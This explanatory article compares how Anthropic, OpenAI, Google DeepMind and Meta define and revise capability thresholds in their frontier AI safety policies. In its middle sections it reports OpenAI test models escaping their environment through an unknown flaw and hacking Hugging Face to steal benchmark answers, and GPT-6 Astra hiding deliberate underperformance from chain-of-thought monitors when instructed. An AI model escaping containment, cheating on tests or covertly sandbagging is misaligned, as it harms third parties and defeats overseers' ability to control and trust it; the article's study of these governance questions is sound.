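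Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research four times since introducing it.

| Version | What a model or its effects must reach | Baseline for measuring acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | One threshold: automating an entry-level remote researcher's work, or "dramatic acceleration", meaning two years of progress in one | Average progress from 2018 to early 2024 |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Two thresholds: automating that researcher (AI R&D-4), and two years of progress in one (AI R&D-5) | Average progress from 2018 to early 2024 |
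| 3.0 (February 2026) | "Compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 to 3.3 (April to May 2026) | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or double the rate of progress | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, but further acceleration must be likely and not merely possible | That rate and also the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI |

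Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Because progress compounds, this squares the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold a year and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold growth in effective compute

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth

Growing 18-fold would not be enough, since that is twice the growth factor but only about 1.3 times the rate.

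In version 2.2, Anthropic applied the same method to historical figures. It estimated that compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms had contributed a factor of 2.8 and improvements after pretraining a factor of 3. Together these give about 35-fold growth a year, or 1,225-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

Version 3.0 left it unclear whether AI had to double the rate of progress or only researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies progress, which is much harder to double. Suppose algorithms and compute each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. If AI made researchers twice as productive and algorithms consequently improved at double the rate, algorithms would improve ninefold in a year. Compute would still grow threefold because the company can't buy chips any faster,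 so the combined gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal rate. Doubling the rate of progress would take an 81-fold gain. With the same growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their normal rate.

Version 3.1 replaced a historical baseline that outsiders can estimate with the rate that would have occurred without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic nevertheless described the changes in this version as clarifications that didn't significantly alter the policy's substance.

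Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose annual progress was ninefold before AI contributed much, would since have slowed to threefold without AI, and remains ninefold with AI's help. Ninefold growth is double the rate of threefold growth, because tripling twice gives ninefold, so this would satisfy the numerical part of the test under version 3.1. Under version 3.4, progress must also be double the earlier ninefold rate, so the model would need to raise it to 81-fold a year.

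Anthropic said it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown, progress may well stay steady. The definition is coherent, but AI could become responsible for half of all progress, as in the example, without crossing this part of the threshold. The other part, replacing all the research staff, would apply only much later.

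Each time Anthropic raises the threshold for automated research, it postpones other duties along with the safeguards for that capability. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable," and Anthropic's promises to delay a model depend on that term. The requirement for an outside review of a Risk Report also depends on it, applying only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

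### The threshold for new weapons

Anthropic has also rewritten its higher threshold for weapons, first called CBRN-4 and now "novel chemical/biological weapons production".

| Version | Who the model helps | What the model does for them | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes. In practice, a team with the skills of new biology PhDs | Brings the team close to a world-class state weapons programme | Not specified |
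| 3.0 to 3.2 (February to April 2026) | Attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | "Significantly help" them make or obtain weapons and use them | "Far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that the team can complete the whole process | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

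Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason and suggest it may consider these weapons unlikely to cause a catastrophe on this scale.

Version 3.3 is looser in one way and stricter in another. A model that greatly sped up an expert team's work would count under version 3.0 even if the team still needed a rare specialist, but not under version 3.3. However, a model that replaced the specialist would now count if the weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19. Previously the damage had to be far greater.

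Anthropic said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) accepts scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes.

The revision took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model, when the Commerce Department restricted them on 12 June. According to gentic.news, the company concluded that Mythos 5 met the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, and applied the protections for both thresholds. The public can't tell whether the model would have met the earlier wording. This matters less for now because those protections already include most of what Anthropic's plan calls for at the higher threshold.

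### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering its models and activities up to 15 July. The report applied a new definition of the AI research threshold from version 3.4 of the policy, which had taken effect on 8 July, a week before the coverage period ended.

Anthropic found that its models had not reached that threshold and kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic was less confident than in February because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic also did not declare that its models had met the threshold for new weapons, but stressed that it was substantially uncertain about that risk.

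The report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. But on Anthropic's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, a lead Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

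These scores don't show whether Model 2 is close to the threshold. The policy doesn't specify what score would correspond to replacing the research staff, and Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor. Model 2 might also be specialised for research inside the company, in which case a general index would understate how much it accelerates AI development.

An outside reviewer with access to the full report could examine that possibility. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which advises on the policy and oversees parts of it, has had the power to request such a review since April. Mowshowitz reports that the Trust didn't request one for this report and recommends that it do so next time.

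### The dispute over loosening

Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Anthropic or any other leading laboratory will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects a laboratory to add safeguards for an obviously dangerous model that technically falls short of a threshold. He accepts that companies may sometimes relax a rule, but he wants a much higher bar for changing one when a decision is pending, because a company in a hurry to release a model will tend to find reasons why the rule shouldn't count.

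Anthropic's main defence is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also says that defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet would have undermined the policy's purpose, so it chose to state openly what it could not achieve alone.

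Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, adds that the old thresholds distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so it was under strong pressure to find that its models hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He also argues that a company can't foresee which commitments will still make sense years later, and that rigid commitments may force it to spend effort on the wrong precautions. On this view, critics should judge each revision by whether it improves the policy, without presuming that every relaxation is a breach of faith.

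The argument about pressure is a good reason to remove penalties that discourage honest reporting, but it also confirms the critics' suspicion that the company's findings about its own models are under commercial pressure. Removing the pause reduces that pressure but doesn't end it, since "highly capable" models still bring extra duties. The news site gentic.news identifies another bias, which would exist even without commercial pressure. When tests can't measure an ability well, evaluators are likely to conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold. The site suggests intermediate warning levels that would take effect on weaker evidence.

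Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They are less worried than other critics because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the footnote about competitors had already made the promise conditional. They would rather Anthropic be honest about what it won't do than keep a commitment it won't follow, and they value the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models.

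They also criticise Anthropic for not correcting the many people who thought the old promise was binding. In the new system, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports. Other companies modelled their policies on the RSP, so Williams and Freund fear that some will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

Anthropic has sometimes added protections when a model might have reached a threshold, instead of moving the threshold. It activated ASL-3, despite some drawbacks, when it could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive, and it has applied the protections for its new-weapons threshold before declaring that threshold met. The evidence that Anthropic has loosened its thresholds is strongest for AI research. The company dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after reporting that it was hard to rule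 out, and the July 2026 revision made the remaining threshold harder to cross while Anthropic was growing less certain that its models were below it. Anthropic's stated reason for the July change may be sound, but the company could remove much of the suspicion by assessing each new model under both the previous and current wording and publishing both results.

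## OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under a voluntary policy called the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September 2026 it rated a model Critical, the top level, for the first time. It released that model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public two days later. OpenAI had promised in the framework to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified strong enough safeguards. About six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own implied commitment to pause, so Astra is a rare test of what a company does when a model reaches the highest threshold in its policy.

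### From four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out three months after Anthropic's first policy. It set Low, Medium, High and Critical levels for each of four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was High or lower. A model that first scored High for cybersecurity could therefore be released if training it to refuse harmful requests lowered its score to Medium.

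OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reduced the levels to High and Critical. OpenAI said Low and Medium had played no part in its decisions. It also stopped rescoring models after adding safeguards, a method it now considered flawed. The labels have since described what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough, so a model can go on sale while keeping its Critical label.

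A model rated High significantly increases existing risks of severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

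| Cyber level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Builds valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets |
| Critical, first condition | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects | Does so in many hardened, critical systems |
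| Critical, second condition | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | The same |

To meet the first condition in the current text, a model with suitable tools must be able to work "without human intervention" to develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world ...". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one that its owners have specially protected. Alternatively, the model must be able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person has given it only a high-level goal.

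Probably no model could have satisfied the 2023 wording about all software projects, so the new first condition is easier to meet, which makes the policy stricter in that respect. Even so, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the Critical cyber threshold extremely high and the High threshold vague. Less than 17 months after the rewrite, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

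Other changes made the policy looser. In 2023 a model counted as Critical if it could get past OpenAI's security and copy itself out, or survive and replicate on the internet with little human instruction. OpenAI has since moved autonomous replication to a new list of "Research Categories", which it studies but which have no High or Critical levels. It also raised the Critical threshold for automated research. In 2023 a model met that threshold if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. Now it must be a superhuman research scientist, or must produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires only a doubling of the rate of progress, though from a different baseline.

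### The removal of persuasion

The 2023 framework rated a model Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI warned that such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many persuasion risks needed a response from society as a whole. It now handles these risks through other policies, including limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

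Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this argument unconvincing. He accepts that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from doing its part, and he points to the old Critical threshold.

OpenAI's reasoning works for the old Medium level, which described a model about as persuasive as an ordinary opinion article, but much less well for a model that could control governments, since that harm would surely count as severe. OpenAI could have kept only the Critical level for persuasion, or made persuasion a Research Category, as it did with nuclear weapons. Under the current framework, no increase in a model's persuasive ability leads to stronger safeguards.

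### The clause about rivals

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

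The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards prevent little harm if attackers can get the same help from a less protected model. But every developer can make this argument. If all of them had such a clause, one careless release would let the rest lower their safeguards to just above that developer's, and each could truthfully say that its own change had added little risk. The requirement to stay more protective prevents OpenAI from matching the worst developer, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safeguards.

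Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar exception in a footnote. OpenAI's conditions are more detailed, and it has to announce any use of the clause publicly. OpenAI did not rely on the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed sentence

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. But the model had passed all three of the company's cyber tests, which covered hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on a simulated network. Earlier models had failed at least one. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for High but not sufficient, so the results only meant it couldn't rule out High. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 protections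 on the same kind of evidence.

A High cyber rating calls for several safeguards, including one meant to stop misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who supervise it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without this safeguard. OpenAI replied that the safeguard was not required.

| Text or reading | When the safeguards apply |
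|---|---|
| The framework's list of safeguards for High cyber models | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment |
| The Midas Project's reading | Whenever a model is High for cybersecurity |
| OpenAI's reading | Only when the model is High for cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI explains in the neighbouring column of the same table that a model that can get around monitoring and other controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's handling of every other risk.

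The wording favours the Midas Project's reading, because the list of safeguards states other conditions explicitly, such as that protections against misuse apply to external deployment, but doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose better, since the danger described in the neighbouring column depends on autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report released with the model. Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, answered that it didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if OpenAI's clarification was correct, it came too late for anyone to object before the release.

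The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to, and mainly over who must prove what. In an appendix to the framework, OpenAI lists ways to meet the misalignment standard, and one is to show that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could therefore have complied by making a documented case that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI told Fortune that indirect tests and its own experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model, but also that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI assumed that the model was High for hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy despite similar uncertainty.

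The complaint relied on California's SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its own published framework. A spokesperson for the state attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Did the Hugging Face models meet the Critical definition?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure what they could do. They broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*

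OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, also thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but saw room for dispute. The first condition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have included the most severe exploits, such as those that give control of a computer's operating system.

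The first condition also requires success in many critical systems, which one attack on one company can hardly demonstrate. The critics have a stronger case under the second condition, which sets no minimum number of targets. OpenAI had asked the models to solve a benchmark, and the models planned and carried out the attack on Hugging Face themselves. The remaining questions are whether the strategy was novel and whether the targets were hardened. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which makes it harder for the company to argue that the attack was routine.

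Nolan put the question to OpenAI, which didn't answer directly but promised a technical report. OpenAI later said Astra was the first model it had designated Critical, which implied that the unreleased model had not received that rating. OpenAI also said Astra had played no part in the attack.

The incident also revived the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and that even OpenAI's reading now required the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI could respond that a test run isn't a "large-scale internal deployment". The text may support that response, but it would leave a dangerous model without the safeguards while OpenAI tests how dangerous it is. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered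 every training run or other internal run in which models used tools.

### The evidence for rating Astra Critical

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had concluded this the night before from preliminary tests and expert assessments. After more testing, it announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the Critical threshold.

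OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws during training, so it built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

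The tests most relevant to the Critical definition were attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task). The experts supervised for safety and checked results but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In a separate test, it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control of the machine within 12 hours.

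Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The case for Critical therefore depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. OpenAI's tests show that Astra can break into one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. Irregular's results add a wider variety of targets, but its standard for a fully hardened target seems stricter than OpenAI's. When OpenAI explained the rating in plain language, it said Astra could exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, and left out the phrase about all severity levels that Johnston had found unclear.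 OpenAI could have used these results to justify withholding the label, so it was being cautious when it applied it.

The second condition concerns whole attacks, which OpenAI's software tests covered less well. Irregular tested this ability with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long hacking tasks. According to OpenAI, Astra solved nine at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, 32 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra also solved 20 of 22 challenges in another set, though its average success rate was only 52 percent on those testing evasion. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

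These results support the rating but don't prove it correct. Irregular ran its tests in isolated environments without access to the public internet. The second condition also requires a new strategy and a hardened target, and completing a long attack in those environments doesn't show either.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

In the framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but in practice it acted more gradually.

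| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What it paused or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks after the July incident | No Critical finding announced | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra |
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller training continued |
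| 28 August | No new rating | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Critical | Still held back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Critical | Released Astra |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release.

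Still, OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. Whether it kept its promise depends first on when the promise took effect. If that was 1 September, the date of the formal rating, OpenAI already had safeguards that it considered sufficient, so it had no reason to halt. If it was 7 August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical, the company arguably should have stopped work on the model that day. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that level, and the framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

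The answer also depends on what ends a halt, and under the framework OpenAI only has to specify a Critical standard to end one. On 7 August OpenAI listed new controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, and allowed only work that met them to continue. If that list was the Critical standard, the duty to halt began and ended that day.

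Outsiders can't check this, because the 2025 framework has no standard for Critical models, and its appendix describes safeguards only for High ones. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but it rated and released Astra under the 2025 definitions. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

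OpenAI seems to have slowed down enough to lose time and money, but not as much as the word "halt" suggests. Its wording allowed this because the company decides when a model is Critical, what the Critical standard is and when it has met that standard. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. The board can reverse a decision. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

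### The safeguards at release

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm from Astra. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, the model refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also added a system that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

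To test whether Astra might repeat the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Such results would also have been relevant under OpenAI's 2023 framework, which required dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks without explicit instructions.

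OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Monitoring relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught less than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In a separate hacking test, a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

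A model that can hide its ability could also score below a threshold on purpose and receive too low a rating. OpenAI rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement partly because it scored 78 percent, under the company's threshold, on a test of finding bugs in research experiments. When Astra hid its ability, OpenAI had instructed it to, so those results don't show that it does this unprompted. But they weaken any argument that uses a low score to rule out a capability level.

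### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the safety and security framework that OpenAI must have as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice. The document's threshold of harm is close to California's, and therefore much lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

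The document has three tiers instead of two levels.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Help with known methods of attack | Nearly the same as High, with substantial help to small organisations | Practically the same as Critical |
| CBRN weapons | Little or no advantage, or minor help to experts | Same as High for biological and chemical weapons | Same as Critical for biological and chemical weapons |
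| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks but deceives only when heavily prompted | Works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | No tiers | No tiers |

Tier 1 covers models that would be below High, much as Low and Medium did in 2023. Persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its own policy in 2025, has also returned as "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that the EU Code requires companies to cover. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers to monitor how people use its models after release. The Code calls for measurable tiers for each risk, so the public version is weakest on this one.

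The Preparedness Framework has no exact equivalent of loss of control, but it covers parts of it under AI self-improvement and the Research Categories. Tier 2 includes the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. Astra's results come close to this, though the monitor with access to its actions was much harder to evade.

Astra also creates a problem at the top of the scale. The Tier 3 definition for cyberattacks is practically the same as Critical, so a model that meets one meets the other. The Code requires at least one tier that a company's model hasn't reached, but the public document has no Tier 4. OpenAI would need to add one, unless the full version that regulators can see already has one.

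California can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company has designated under SB 53. The EU can enforce the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, and can use the same framework to judge whether OpenAI has met them. OpenAI presents the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires.

The separation weakens the legal force of OpenAI's strongest promise, because the Frontier Governance Framework contains no commitment to halt development at Tier 3. In the framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and says it may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, so most of the decisions about Astra in August fell outside it. It also omits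 the sentence at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so a similar complaint about a later model would be harder to make.

A lawyer could still try to enforce the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that it and the newer document "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes deployment decisions. But describing a practice in the Preparedness Framework doesn't make it part of the newer document, and OpenAI explains at length that the two have different purposes. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would be a better basis for legal action. If OpenAI publicly claimed to have halted development of a Critical model when it had not, California could act on the false claim even though it couldn't enforce the promise to halt.

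## Capability levels at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published safety policies for their most capable models. The list includes Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. METR identifies capability thresholds as a common element of the policies.

Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by describing dangerous abilities in words, and it adds an earlier warning point. Meta starts from the disasters it wants to prevent, and xAI for a time used fixed test scores. All three have rewritten their policies since METR surveyed them.

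### Google DeepMind's critical levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, centres on "Critical Capability Levels" (CCLs). Without added safeguards, a model at one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To define a level, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so.

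| Critical level | What a model must do to reach it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on that scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm on that scale | 2+ |
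| AI research acceleration 1 | Have already helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research automation 1 | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow RAND's scale, except for 2+, which Google DeepMind added. It means RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Version 3.1 raised the recommendation for the first three rows to 2+.

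None of the definitions contains a number. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't put a figure on "severe". For AI research, it requires only a substantial acceleration of progress, while Anthropic requires a doubling. Google DeepMind's automation threshold is harder to meet in one respect, because a model that could replace the research staff at four times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's.

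Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which cover significant but less than severe harm. The two so far are a lower level for CBRN weapons and a level for models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight, so that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that they would significantly undermine human control. Doubt is therefore a reason to apply the second label, as it was when Anthropic had to make an affirmative case. Once a model reaches this second level, the company periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside Google.

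### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier finding of acceptable risk. A model could therefore reach one of these levels between assessments, so the company sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level.

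Suppose, using invented figures, that Google DeepMind believes a model that solves 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks would reach the critical level for cyber, and expects scores to rise by up to 15 percentage points before the next assessment. It would set the alert threshold at 45 percent. A model that scored 48 percent would not have reached the critical level, but its successor might. If progress sped up to 25 points between assessments, the company would have to lower the alert threshold to 35 percent to get the same warning. The real thresholds can also depend on expert judgment, and the framework doesn't disclose them.

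When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines how close the model is to the critical level, consults experts as needed and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves adding safeguards. But if the company concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

Moving the alert threshold can be reasonable, for example when the tests turn out to be easier than real attacks. But the company that set the threshold can also move it after a model has reached it, and the framework doesn't commit the company to publishing the old and new values. Anthropic tried a similar buffer and dropped it in 2024.

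When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For misuse risks, the company needs the safety case to release the model externally, but not to use it internally or develop it further. Further development does depend on security, but Google DeepMind can accept less security than recommended if that matches what other developers apply to similar models.

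Google DeepMind can also take rivals' models into account when it decides whether to release its own. If a similarly capable model with weak safeguards is already public, the company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI has a comparable clause but must publicly announce that it is using it. Rivals' releases don't change Google DeepMind's critical levels, because the company measures the added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI.

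### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta once included the comparison with rivals in the threshold itself. It published its first policy in February 2025 and replaced it on 7 April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Both versions begin with outcomes, such as low-skilled attackers obtaining known chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta describes "threat scenarios" that could bring it about, identifies the abilities a model would need in order to contribute, and designs tests for those abilities.

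Meta lists an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about as described without general-purpose AI. The current list has three cyber outcomes, three chemical and biological ones, and two in which Meta can no longer test or monitor its models. Meta argues that outcomes stay relevant longer than lists of abilities, which change with the technology.

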